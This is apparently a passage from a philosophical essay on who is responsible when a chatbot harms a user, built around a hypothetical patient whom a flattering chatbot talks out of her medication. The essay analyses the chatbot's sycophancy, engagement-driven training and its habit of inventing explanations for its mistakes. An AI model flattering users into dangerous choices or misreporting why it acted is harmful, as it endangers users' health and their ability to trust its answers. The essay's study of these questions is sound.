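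But many of those users understood the risks of flattery and lost privacy quite well, and carried on anyway. Eom and colleagues see this as a sign that meaningful consent has broken down. It could equally mean that the users thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Eom and colleagues recruited them through online communities for people with AI companions, so they heard little from anyone who had weighed the same risks and left.

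A patient who signs a consent form accepts the risks of surgery but does not accept a careless surgeon. Similarly, Nora may have accepted that a chatbot makes mistakes without accepting one that argued against every doubt she raised. A clear warning not to rely on the chatbot for medical decisions would still increase her share of the responsibility, because it would have given her another reason to ring her doctor, but it would not remove the company's share.

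### Loyalty and the business model

Lange divides what developers owe into four duties: loyalty, candour, good faith and care. Loyalty forbids a developer from letting its own interests shape the system at the user's expense. Whether the company breached this duty in Nora's case depends on why the chatbot flattered her.

If the company had trained the system on signals that track whether users are better off, it would have had no conflict of interest. Satisfaction ratings, such as a thumbs-up, are an imperfect measure of people's interests. Lange treats relying on them as a failure of competence at first, and as disloyalty if the company knows they reward flattery but leaves the problem alone because fixing it would reduce engagement. If the company shaped the replies to keep Nora coming back, it was disloyal from the start.

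The company would have been disloyal even if Nora had stayed well. Lange draws a comparison with a trustee who puts trust money into a business from which she profits. The trustee has breached her duty even if the investment does well, because her own interest influenced her judgement. This makes the duty stricter than the test Voinea and colleagues use, but it also means that a breach of loyalty does not by itself make the company responsible for Nora's stroke. A disloyal company could still have given Nora sound advice about her tablets. To connect the disloyalty to the stroke, we would need to show that the disloyalty helped produce the replies that persuaded her.

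Some lawyers doubt that a company of this kind can be loyal to its users at all. The debate began when Balkin (2015) argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* that many online companies owe their users special duties over the information they collect. He compared these companies to doctors and lawyers, who also encourage people to trust them while doing things that people can't monitor. Balkin allowed that the companies' duties might be more limited than a doctor's.

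Khan and Pozen, in *Symposium*, object that Facebook is nothing like a doctor. Its directors already owe duties to shareholders, and what is good for users is often bad for shareholders. Advertisers are its only paying customers, so it has little economic reason to put users first. It supplies a communications network instead of expert judgement, and could run that network while collecting far less personal data.

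The points about expertise and data are weaker against chatbot companies, because a chatbot does offer Nora individual advice and needs some information about her to do so. Erickson therefore derives the duties from the human-like, advisory design of chatbots, whereas Balkin derived them from companies' power over information.

The point about money is harder to answer. Many chatbot companies sell subscriptions, but a company paid by its users can still have as strong a motive to keep Nora talking as one that depends on advertisers. As Eom and colleagues observe, companion apps charge for the continuation of a relationship, so they make money from users' reliance itself.

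The legal scholar Andrew Tuch argues that Khan and Pozen greatly overstate the conflict between users and shareholders. According to *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, accepting Khan and Pozen's criticisms would also undermine regulatory techniques commonly used elsewhere, especially in financial services. Serwin and colleagues add that under Delaware law, directors arguably already have a duty to oversee how their company uses personal data. But they owe that duty to the company, so it would protect Nora only indirectly.

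A conflict of interest does not cancel a duty of loyalty. A judge whose brother is on trial can't be impartial, so she must hand the case to somebody else. Under Lange's similar rule, developers must eliminate a conflict if they can. If they can't, they must stop it from influencing their decisions, for example by separating the staff who pursue engagement from those who design the system's behaviour. If that fails, they must give up the conflicted activity.

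Lange concedes that such separation is harder for AI developers than for financial advisers, because a developer may train its system on the engagement figures themselves, whereas an adviser's commission is distinct from the advice. Khan and Pozen's objection therefore doesn't show that companies lack the duty, but it suggests that some can't fulfil it without changing how they make money. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, they also worry that the idea encourages complacency about the power of large platforms and distracts from stronger regulation. Lange similarly worries that developers will adopt a few internal procedures and claim to have complied. These worries are about how companies and governments might use the idea, not about whether the company wronged Nora.

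### Candour and good faith

The duty of candour requires a developer to tell users what they need to know to protect themselves. The developer could warn them when they sign up that the system tends to agree with them. Lange thinks this is not enough, because people forget the warning or assume it does not apply to their own conversation. The system also has to be candid as it talks to them. For Nora, this would have meant frank answers to her doubts about stopping the tablets. Of the four duties, this one is the most directly connected to her stroke, since such answers might have changed her mind.

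The requirement of good faith applies to a developer's reasons for changing a system that people already use. Lange imagines a company that makes its assistant push back against users more often because it believes this is better for them. The company announces the change in advance and expects to lose engagement, so it is neither secretive nor disloyal. Lange still thinks the company acts wrongly, because users never authorised it to decide what is good for them.

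This looks perverse when applied to Nora, because a chatbot that pushed back might have saved her from a stroke. But in Lange's example there is no sign that the assistant was harming anyone. If the company had discovered that users were giving up necessary medication, the duty of care would have required it to act. It could have done so without overruling Nora's wishes, since a system can state the risks accurately and leave the decision to her. Cases are harder when a company must judge whether a user has a settled preference or no longer recognises what is happening to them. Lange suggests that people independent of the company might review such judgements.

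### Care and the cost of watching users

The duty of care requires developers to make competent decisions and to find out what they need to know to make them. Lange calls this second requirement an obligation to know. Nora read the replies one at a time, so she could easily have missed that the system had answered every doubt she raised over three weeks with an argument. The company had access to many conversations and could have looked for that pattern. On Lange's account, a company that could detect such a pattern but does not look for it is at fault, even if it could not have prevented the harm. The inquiry has to be reasonable, and Lange wants outside reviewers to check any claim that monitoring would be too difficult or expensive.

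Lange also admits that the obligation gives companies more power over users, because companies have to observe users more closely to fulfil it. Two cases from 2026 show how serious this problem is.

OpenAI told Canada's AI minister in a letter that its automated system had flagged a ChatGPT account in June 2025. Staff reviewed and banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for contacting the police. About eight months later, police alleged that the 18-year-old account holder had killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). British Columbia has since sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities, as Moon reported in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

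In the other case, a company apparently did pass on what it saw. According to a Florida arrest report described in Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), Anthropic's safety systems flagged a woman's alleged threats against a sheriff's office in her conversations with its chatbot, Claude. The police became involved after a human review. Anthropic has not confirmed the case. The woman now faces a felony charge (Wilkins, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, 2026).

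The law professor Michael Geist (2026) warns that making companies liable for failing to report private conversations would undermine privacy and encourage surveillance. Geist would start by requiring companies to publish their standards for reporting users and yearly figures on how often they report them.

Fiduciary theory supports both privacy and monitoring. Balkin developed it partly to protect people's privacy, including from the government. Erickson thinks a fiduciary chatbot should keep users' information confidential except in extraordinary circumstances, such as a criminal investigation. Lange, however, uses the theory to argue for more monitoring.

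The conflict is milder in Nora's case. She was no danger to anyone else, so the company had no reason to report her or even to identify her. It could have looked for the pattern across many conversations and then corrected the system, though users would still have lost some privacy because software or staff would have had to go through conversations about their illnesses. The company could also have tested the chatbot on invented patients before release without affecting anyone's privacy, but a scripted patient might not reproduce what happens when a real one confides in the system for weeks.

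A company might avoid the obligation by building a system whose conversations it can't read. Lange accepts this if the company's purpose is to protect privacy, but not if it is to avoid learning about harm. Since the two systems could be technically identical, Lange wants companies to document their reasons so that others can review them.

### Models that people run themselves

Worries about privacy can also lead people to use systems that no company monitors. Two of the people Eom and colleagues interviewed ran AI models on their own computers. They could because some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

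Lange's account does not cover such models, and the argument from control is also much weaker for them. If Nora had talked to a model running on her own laptop, its developer could not have seen her conversations or corrected her copy. In those respects, it would have been in Goethe's position after publication. It would still be responsible for its earlier decisions, including which answers to reward in training, how to test the model and whether to release it.

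When one company trains a model and another runs it for users, Lange divides the duties by what each company controls. The company that sets the training goals owes users loyalty in setting them, and the company that monitors and revises the system owes users care and good faith. If Nora ran the model on her own laptop, there would be no second company to monitor and revise it, and only she could notice that the conversations were going wrong, even though they were misleading her.

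## The view that no one is fully responsible

Nora should have rung her doctor, and the company should have trained its chatbot to be more frank. But Nora did not realise how badly the replies were misleading her, and nobody at the company knew she existed. Even if we add Nora's share of the responsibility to the company's, there may be a responsibility gap, a remainder that nobody answers for.

A responsibility gap can exist even when several people are partly at fault. The survey article *Responsibility Gaps* defines it as a mismatch between the responsibility we strongly feel someone should bear and the amount we can assign under leading theories. One of its examples is a ferry that sank in the English Channel in March 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found the company running it extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify individuals who were seriously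 enough at fault. There is no gap when a storm destroys a house despite every reasonable precaution, because nobody could reasonably expect a person to answer for it. To find a gap in Nora's case, we would have to show both that someone ought to answer for what happened and that nobody properly can.

### Matthias and the machine that learns

The philosopher and former programmer Andreas Matthias introduced the idea that AI creates responsibility gaps. His paper *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the way we usually divide responsibility for machines. A manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the user by telling the user what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If someone burns down their house with an ordinary candle, we blame them. If the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer, because users do not expect candles to explode.

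Machines that keep learning after they are sold upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines an elevator in an office tower that adapts to the flow of passengers. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the elevator had changed its own settings since it was installed. The manufacturer also could not have removed all such errors in advance, because the elevator learns by trial and error.

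The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and could know what it would do.
2. The makers of a machine that learns in use cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
3. Its users cannot do so either, because no manual can tell them what it will have learned.
4. The machine is not the kind of thing that can be responsible.
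5. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines cause.

Matthias says little about the fourth step. *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, by Oimann and Tollon, makes it explicit. Matthias adds that modern societies won't give up learning machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work. He concludes that the gap will grow unless we change our moral practices and laws.

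The argument's step about makers is weaker for chatbots than for elevators. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) explains that a language model's parameters stay fixed while people use it. A chatbot draws on the conversation so far and on stored notes when it seems to learn about Nora, and the company controls retraining. The company still could not have predicted the sentence about Nora's mother, so the argument has to rest on unpredictability alone.

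Matthias anticipates the objection that makers can at least predict how often a machine will go wrong. He replies that a figure such as "97 per cent of elevators work almost perfectly" does not guarantee that any particular elevator will. That is a good reason not to blame the manufacturer for a single delay, but it does not excuse a chatbot company, which can measure and reduce its system's tendency to endorse users' mistakes. Oimann and Tollon describe a similar argument by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich that a military commander may control the risk of a harm without controlling the harm itself.

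Since that tendency is what harmed Nora, Matthias's argument does little to excuse the company. It applies better to a model that Nora runs on her own laptop, if the developer trained it carefully and thorough tests showed no sign of flattery. The developer would then have taken reasonable care and could not correct her copy, and Nora would have had less reason for suspicion. Matthias himself treats the problem as fixable. According to The Irish Times (2023), he thinks closing the gap means tackling large companies such as Google and Apple.

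### Weapons, punishment and four kinds of gap

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons. As Oimann and Tollon explain, Sparrow describes a machine with too little autonomy to be responsible for its actions but enough to relieve the people around it of responsibility. Its programmers can't foresee what it will do once it has learned from its surroundings, and its commander's orders no longer directly determine its targets. Sparrow thinks a machine could be responsible only if it had inner states as complex as ours and could express them in ways that made moral demands on us.

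Sparrow's case also rests on a stronger expectation that someone must be responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with him that someone must be responsible for every action in a military conflict. Few people would insist that someone must be responsible every time an elevator is late. Medical advice falls in between, since we expect anyone who tells a patient to stop taking a drug to be able to justify it.

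In a 2016 paper, the philosopher John Danaher draws on psychological evidence that people have a deep desire to punish those who cause harm. If robots cause more of the harm and nobody deserves punishment for it, that desire will have no proper target. Danaher calls this a retribution gap. Oimann and Tollon point out that it could remain even if we settled who was responsible. If a court ordered the company to pay Nora damages, for example, her son may still want to see a culprit punished, but find only many people who each made an ordinary mistake.

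The philosopher Steven Kraaijeveld objects that our urge to punish is a poor guide to who deserves blame. He seems right, but the urge can do damage even when it is mistaken. According to *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021), Danaher also observed that people may look for a scapegoat. Going by the operators in Elish's study of accidents, the scapegoat in Nora's case could easily be Nora herself.

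Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps, the gap in culpability. It arises when, for example, an automated car crashes and nobody involved could have predicted or prevented it. A second gap concerns what they call moral accountability, which is close to answerability. A doctor who relies on diagnostic software may be unable to explain to her patient why it reached its conclusion. A third gap, in public accountability, arises when a government buys software from a private firm and citizens cannot find out why it refused them a benefit. The fourth, in active responsibility, arises when the people who build or use AI don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or are unable or unmotivated to fulfil it.

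The gap in active responsibility fits the company in Nora's case fairly well. Its managers may sincerely have believed that agreeable answers made users happy and that what users did next was not their concern. But a manager who overlooks a duty is at fault if she ought to have known about it, just as John was at fault if he threw away the gym's instruction booklet unread. So this gap explains how the harm came about, but it doesn't show that nobody is to blame.

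*Responsibility Gaps* questions whether it helps to treat all four gaps as one problem. Explaining how the software works may satisfy a citizen who wants to understand a decision, but it does not make anyone blameworthy for a bad one. Still, the division shows that gaps do not depend on machines that learn. Bureaucracies and corporations created them long before AI did, as the ferry disaster illustrates.

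### An assurance with nobody behind it

Suppose Nora asks in the second week whether stopping her tablets is dangerous, and the chatbot replies that it is safe for someone like her. Even before we consider the stroke, it is hard to say who gave her this false assurance.

Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* (2025), argues that conversation creates its own kind of responsibility gap. Löhr starts with speech acts, the things people do by speaking, such as asserting, promising and ordering. An assertion normally commits the speaker to its truth, and a promise commits the speaker to doing something. The speaker owes these commitments to a particular person. If a friend tells you that the bank is open on Sunday and you find it shut, she owes you an apology or an excuse, but owes nothing to other people in the street. A drunk driver, by contrast, is accountable to the whole community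 as well as to the people he injures.

Löhr then argues that we have no other way to describe what chatbots do. We say that the chatbot told Nora it was safe to stop, and "told" implies that someone has made a commitment to her. But a chatbot does not seem able to owe anyone anything, and no human has made the commitment either. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap, and it can arise even when no one is physically harmed.

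The usual answer is that a chatbot is a proxy speaker, making commitments on behalf of the people or company behind it. The philosopher Philip Nickel, whom Löhr criticises, calls it "absurd" to hold a computer accountable for its promises. Löhr accepts the proxy account for simple transactions. If you ask Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, to order chocolate but socks arrive, Amazon owes you an apology, not Alexa.

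But Löhr also imagines a future Alexa that spends a year learning about its owner. It says that the sun is shining when it isn't, and it fails to turn on the oven at six as instructed, so its owner comes home to cold food. Complaining to Amazon would be pointless, because Amazon sold a device that has to learn from its mistakes, and its technicians may find nothing wrong with it. If the mistakes continue for many months, Amazon has sold a defective product and broken its own promise about it, but that is different from having told the owner that the sun was shining. The company's commitments therefore differ from those that the chatbot's words seem to create.

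At first sight, this fits Nora's case well. A doctor who gave her the same assurance would have owed her the truth, good grounds for it and, after the stroke, an apology. The chatbot can produce an apology, but it has nothing to lose by being wrong. Löhr quotes Butlin and Viebahn, who argue that such systems have no interests, so a loss of credibility cannot be bad for them. Bertina and Shakeri describe relationships like Nora's with the chatbot as "advisory intimacy without a subject". The company could truthfully say that nobody there told Nora it was safe to stop. Even if it paid for her care and admitted that it had trained the system badly, it would not itself have given her the assurance.

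In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Susienka describes a related loss that can occur even when the advice is right. Susienka argues that when a judge or doctor makes a grave decision about someone, that person deserves a decision-maker who appreciates what is at stake for them. Even if stopping the tablets had been safe, Nora's assurance would have come from a chatbot that did not grasp what a stroke would mean to her. But Susienka is writing about institutions that hand over decisions about other people. Nora made her own decision, and she had a doctor who could have given her the human attention that the chatbot lacked.

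Löhr's argument against the proxy account is weaker in Nora's case than in the oven owner's. Her chatbot was not a new device that needed a year to settle in, so the company can't excuse the assurance as part of a learning process. Unpredictability also doesn't prevent one party from speaking for another. A new shop assistant may tell a customer something the shop's owner would never have expected, and the owner often has to stand by it. Löhr's examples also involve small inconveniences, whereas Nora was relying on an assistant designed to invite her to confide in and trust it. These are good reasons to think the company ought to stand behind the assurance, but they do not establish that it already did, particularly if its terms of service said the opposite.

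Löhr concludes that we must either broaden our idea of responsibility so that chatbots can bear some of it, which Löhr prefers, or accept that chatbots do not really speak. Philosophers disagree about whether they do. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find the objections to chatbot assertion weighty but think we should still take the idea seriously. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) rules out chatbot assertion, relying on the more doubtful premise that language models cannot learn or understand causal relations.

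If chatbots do not speak, however, the gap in Nora's case is smaller. Someone who puts a realistic dummy of a police officer at a junction is responsible for the resulting crash, even though the dummy gave no orders. Similarly, if the chatbot asserted nothing, the company supplied a product whose output Nora predictably mistook for an assurance. Löhr says that on this view, companies use chatbots to deceive or mislead people into thinking that the machines speak. The company itself would then have done wrong, and we would not need to find anyone who made the assertion.

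### Whether there is a gap at all

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates gaps in responsibility. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his main argument as a dilemma. If we can trace responsibility for the harm to human beings, they are responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame, it is a mistake to demand that someone be responsible, so again there is no gap.

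Tigard disputes the assumption that someone ought to answer for the harm, not Matthias's steps about control. The second half of the argument needs more support, because our inability to find a proper target does not show that the demand for one was mistaken. If it did, the ferry disaster would pose no problem, since the courts' failure to find a sufficiently guilty individual would prove that nobody should have looked for one. We need an independent test of whether the demand is reasonable.

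*Responsibility Gaps* reports Himmelreich's view that a responsibility gap exists when a very simple agent does something for which nobody is responsible, but for which a human would have been. A human adviser who spent three weeks arguing away Nora's doubts about a dangerous decision would clearly have been responsible for the advice. If the chatbot counts as even a simple agent, the stroke is unlike harm caused by a storm, and it is reasonable to ask who should answer for it. Whether there is a gap then depends on whether the company can give a proper answer, which the first half of Tigard's argument addresses.

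Löhr believes that the speech act version escapes Tigard's objection because, although we can call a delayed elevator an accident, we can't describe a conversation with a chatbot without implying that someone has made a commitment. This argument relies too heavily on our vocabulary. We also say that a clock "tells" the time, without implying any commitment. Löhr concedes that speech acts only normally have these moral consequences and that we might be able to describe them in other terms. Tigard can therefore reply that "the chatbot told her" is a convenient way of speaking that creates no obligation to Nora. This reply works for a casual remark about the weather. It is less convincing for the assurance Nora received, because a company invited her to rely on its product's answers and she did, which gives her a complaint that does not depend on the word "told".

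Tigard also argues that responsibility involves more than blame, and that we already adapt our demands to many kinds of individuals. We hold people accountable for dogs that bite, and we can require technology to do better in future. But Tigard accepts in the later *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* that such demands make sense only if their target can hear, understand and respond appropriately. Chatbots respond readily, but they often invent explanations when people challenge their mistakes, as Vallor and Vierkant (2024) point out in *Find the Gap*. If Nora asks the chatbot why it brought up her mother, she may get a fluent answer with no connection to the real cause.

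Vallor and Vierkant challenge the premise that responsibility depends on control and knowledge. They cite psychological research suggesting that hunger, tiredness and hidden biases influence our choices more than we realise, though they note that some of these findings are disputed. People often don't know why they acted, yet we hold them responsible. Vallor and Vierkant argue that doing so is justified because it helps people become better moral agents, and that it works because the people involved are vulnerable to one another. A doctor who misled Nora would have to face her and might lose sleep over it. The chatbot can do neither, and the staff who shaped it are so far from her that they may never learn what happened.

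Control still matters despite this research, since an ordinary adult choosing what to say has far more of it than a person under hypnosis. But Vallor and Vierkant's account explains what is missing from the chatbot's assurance better than Löhr's does. Nora cannot name a speaker who owed her the truth, and there was also no one on the other side of the conversation who could feel the force of her complaint. Companies could partly remedy this, for instance by making senior staff meet people their products have harmed.

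Oimann and Tollon take no side in the dispute over whether gaps exist, which they trace to an older disagreement in philosophy. On one view, people are responsible because they have certain capacities, such as control, and we should blame only those who have them. On the other, which many philosophers find in P.F. Strawson's 1962 paper *Freedom and Resentment*, our practices of holding one another responsible come first, and reactions such as resentment help determine who is responsible. Matthias's first step assumes the first view. Someone who holds the second can reject that step and treat a supposed gap as a sign that our practices need to change.

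If our practices determine who is responsible, it seems that toddlers would become responsible for their actions once enough people began to blame them. Defenders of this view reply that a reaction must also be fitting, but then they need to explain what makes it fitting. Those who base responsibility on capacities, in turn, have to explain why people in experiments readily blame robots, which supposedly lack the right capacities.

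Of the seven authors whom Oimann and Tollon examined, none both started from our practices of holding one another responsible and believed in a responsibility gap. Löhr comes close. Löhr's speech act argument starts from the way people hold one another to their words and draws on Strawson's account of resentment, yet it concludes that there is a gap. Showing that Matthias relies on a disputed theory of responsibility therefore does not refute Löhr's version, though it does show where that version needs more support. If our practices come first, the way people treat chatbots could eventually change who owes what to whom, and the gap may close if our habits change.

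### Taking responsibility afterwards

In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener (2022) assumes for the sake of argument that responsibility gaps exist and asks whether someone could close one by declaring that they take responsibility for the harm. Just as people can make an operation permissible by consenting to it, perhaps they can make themselves responsible for a harm through such a declaration.

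Champagne and Tonkens proposed that a person of high enough standing could sign a "blank check", accepting in advance responsibility for whatever autonomous weapons do. Kiener rejects the idea that a commander could accept blame and punishment in this way, partly because volunteering for punishment does not make anyone deserve it. Kiener instead proposes that people can take on answerability, either before or after the harm happens. This challenges the assumption that responsibility, at least in the sense of owing someone an answer, can come only from control and foresight.

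The proposal suits Löhr's gap particularly well because the gap is a missing commitment, and people create commitments by speaking. If the head of the company wrote to Nora after her stroke to say that the company answers for what its chatbot told her, Nora would have someone who owed her an explanation. The company might be unable to say why the chatbot produced a particular sentence, but it could explain which responses it had rewarded, what its tests had shown and why it released the system.

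A declaration made after the stroke can't change the fact that nobody stood behind the assurance when Nora relied on it. But if the company had announced in advance that it stood behind everything its chatbot said about medicines, it would have backed the assurance from the start, and the proxy account would be true. Löhr might object that the company still couldn't control each reply, but people can agree to answer for things they don't control, as someone does when she guarantees a friend's loan.

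Kiener's solution also depends on the right party being willing to take responsibility. Vallor and Vierkant object that it does not fully explain why it matters who does so. A letter from a press officer who had no part in the decisions and faces no consequences would give Nora little of what she is owed. A company can also refuse, as most in effect do when their terms of service disclaim responsibility for what their chatbots say. If Lange is right that inviting people to rely on an assistant creates duties to them, the company is not free to refuse. But in that case it was already answerable, and the responsibility gap was smaller to begin with.

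Some philosophers now think that searching for a missing responsible person distracts from the people already involved. In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) argues that the supposed responsibility gap is either a case of many people each contributing a little or a question about whether groups can be responsible. Kiener has since argued that harm caused by AI tends to involve many responsible parties.

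## The view that responsibility is shared among many contributors

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2025) sees too many responsible people, rather than too few as Matthias did, and thinks the difficulty is deciding what to do about all of them.

Nora's case has so far involved a single company, but real chatbots often have several behind them. Suppose one company trained the language model, and a second licensed it to build the app Nora used. The second company's designers set targets for how often users should come back. Nora's clinic, which prescribed the tablets, did not contact her when she failed to collect her next supply. Both companies, the designers and the clinic contributed to her stroke, as did Nora herself.

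### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) calls this difficulty the problem of many hands. He explains that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Thompson thinks that blaming whoever is in charge distorts responsibility, and so does blaming everybody as a group. Blaming the person in charge can ignore what that person did, and blaming the group treats careless and careful members alike.

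In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing, where she argued that the problem arises at four levels. No single person in a company makes all the decisions about a program. Separate teams write its parts, often using code from elsewhere. The program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable. The hardware can also fail, and it may be hard to tell whether the code or the machine was at fault. Nissenbaum returned to the idea with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*.

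Machine learning adds more contributors. One group chooses the data and the task, another trains and compares versions of the model, and another monitors it after release. Companies also build on models that others have trained, so a single component may already be the work of hundreds of people. Cooper and colleagues think a model's trainer may be partly to blame when another company later misuses it, if the trainer did not make clear what the model was suitable for. (Google's alleged role in Character.AI raises a similar question.) They think such harms are difficult but possible to trace.

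The problem of many hands differs from a responsibility gap because it can arise when several people are fully responsible but outsiders can't easily tell who did what. The flattery in Nora's replies could have come from the ratings used in training, the marking instructions or the app's system prompt. Company records and a few tests might show which.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects the excuse that a designer isn't responsible for the targets she set because somebody else would have set them if she had refused. The same excuse would clear her replacement, and so on, until nobody was responsible for the targets even though somebody had set them.

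Thompson also recommends describing the harm more narrowly. After an oil rig operated by BP exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, no one person could be held responsible for all the damage to wildlife and fishing. But investigators could identify particular mistakes. For example, managers had approved riskier pipes than those the company's standards required. Similarly, nobody at the app company caused Nora's stroke single-handedly, but somebody approved the version of the chatbot she used.

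### Floridi on harm from harmless acts

*Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016) considers a harder case, in which nobody made a mistake. Suppose a rater prefers the kinder of two answers, an engineer gives the app a memory so that users don't have to repeat themselves, and a designer measures success by return visits. Each act seems harmless, but together they could produce a chatbot that brings up Nora's mother whenever Nora hesitates.

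Floridi thinks ethics has trouble with such cases because it concentrates on intentions, which do not combine as causes do. If Alice means to do one thing and Bob means to do another, and the two things together cause a harm, it does not follow that Alice and Bob meant to cause it. Floridi therefore begins with whoever suffered the harm and works backwards:

1. Identify the harmful result.
2. Identify everyone whose actions together caused it.
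3. Treat each of them, by default, as equally and fully responsible.
4. Use laws, codes of conduct and incentives to change what they do.
5. Repeat until the results are acceptable.

The third step adapts a method for training neural networks, in which engineers trace an error in the output back through the network and adjust the connections that produced it. The step also resembles strict liability, under which the law makes people pay for some harms, such as those caused by their animals, even without proof that they were at fault.

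Two Dutch cases show that contributors can sometimes escape this default. Dutch law lets two cyclists ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the Dutch Supreme Court held all three riders in such a group fully responsible, because any of them could easily have fixed the problem. In a 1931 case, however, four boats were moored side by side where the limit was three. The court held only the fourth boat's skipper responsible, because the others would have found it much harder to fix the problem.

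A rater who sees two anonymous answers on a screen cannot correct Nora's chatbot, so she is like one of the first three boats. The app company is more like a cyclist. Floridi's exception therefore returns most of the responsibility to those with the most control. Voinea and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without first treating everyone as responsible.

Floridi accepts that it may seem unfair to hold people responsible for a harm they did not intend, and that in some tragic cases it is. For other cases, Floridi proposes announcing the rule in advance so that people can avoid the harm. But if a school warns that it will punish the whole class for one pupil's noise, the quiet pupils still don't deserve the punishment, even though they could predict it. Floridi's proposal is more convincing as a rule about who must help prevent future harm than as an account of who deserves blame for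 harm that has already happened.

### Kiener on answering without fault

Kiener largely avoids this difficulty by asking only who is answerable. On Kiener's account, someone is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did not neglect that duty. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability.

The main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck, despite taking every reasonable precaution. He wrongs the parents if he tells them that it was just one of those things and has nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks he owes them an account of what happened and of the care he took, even though he does not deserve blame.

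To explain why, Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who argued that a reason does not disappear when we fail to act on it. A father who was supposed to take his children to the beach today, but couldn't, now has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver met his duty to guard against hitting anyone, but the harm happened anyway, so he should do the next best thing, which includes answering the parents' questions.

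Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, not as a proof. David Shoemaker disagrees. He holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, so the driver, whose judgement was sound, is not answerable for hitting the child. Yet the parents would want to hear from the driver in a way they would not want to hear from a passenger who saw everything. Kiener's account explains this difference, because only the driver hit the child.

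It is less clear that the argument extends to everyone who works on a chatbot. A rater who shrugged at the news of Nora's stroke would seem far less callous than a driver who shrugged at the parents. Kiener replies that even a tiny contribution makes someone answerable, though those who contributed more may have a stronger obligation to answer, and it may be reasonable to approach them first.

The more doubtful step is Kiener's assumption that everyone who develops or uses AI has a general duty to guard against its normal risks, as well as duties specific to their role. Testers, for instance, must try unusual cases, and executives must not let commercial goals override safety. If raters have no duty beyond giving honest ratings, they would not be answerable in Nora's case, which would leave perhaps a dozen answerable people instead of a thousand.

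According to Kiener, this abundance creates a dilemma. We can't hold everyone answerable in practice, but picking out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust. One way out is for someone to volunteer to answer. This also strengthens Kiener's earlier proposal about taking responsibility. Critics had objected that nobody can create responsibility just by declaring it, but on the new account the volunteer was already answerable, and volunteering makes it fair to single her out.

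The dilemma seems less serious than Kiener suggests, because there are fair ways to choose. Nora could begin with the head of the app company, who had more control than a tester and knows whom to ask for details. Kiener leaves open whether anyone deserves blame until those questioned have answered. If the head of the company says that testers warned of the problem but the company didn't want to lose its high usage, Nora has found someone to blame.

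### Kutz on joining a common enterprise

Floridi and Kiener both require a contribution to the harm. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people can be accountable for what a group does even if their own part made no difference. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many planes took part that the city would have burned even if any one airman had not taken part. Kutz holds each airman accountable for what they did together, because each intended to play his part in it.

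Gardner (2008), in *Moore on Complicity and Causality*, lists Kutz among writers who think helpers often do not cause the wrongs they help with. Gardner disagrees, arguing that helping is itself a causal contribution, even if the wrong would have happened anyway. The dispute makes little difference for the designer who says somebody else would have set the targets. She contributed to the result on Gardner's view, and she is accountable on Kutz's view because she joined in.

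Kutz's account fits the people at the app company who worked together to bring users back. It fits the raters less well if they did not know what the ratings were for, and it does not fit Nora or her clinic, who never joined the project.

Another difference is that the airmen set out to bomb a city, while the staff set out to make a popular app. To hold the staff accountable for Nora's stroke, we would first have to show that the project was wrong, for instance because they should have expected it to produce flattery that endangered people. Kutz's account would then explain why everyone who knowingly took part is accountable for that wrong, not just whoever wrote the decisive line of code.

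### Whether the shares add up

Talk of sharing responsibility suggests that there is a fixed amount to divide, like a pie. If Nora has 40 per cent of it, the companies can have at most 60, and each new culprit leaves less for everyone else. On this picture, criticising either Nora or the company amounts to making excuses for the other.

Kiener rejects the picture, quoting Michael Zimmerman's remark that to call someone fully responsible "is not to say that he is solely responsible". Suppose two assassins shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either bullet would have been fatal. Each is fully responsible for the murder, because the presence of another killer is no excuse. English criminal law takes a similar approach to helpers. Kaiserman (2021), in *Against Accomplice Liability*, argues for abandoning accomplice liability altogether, but quotes an 1861 statute under which anyone who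 aids or counsels a serious crime can be "punished as a principal offender". The statute does not reduce the main offender's punishment because a helper is also punished.

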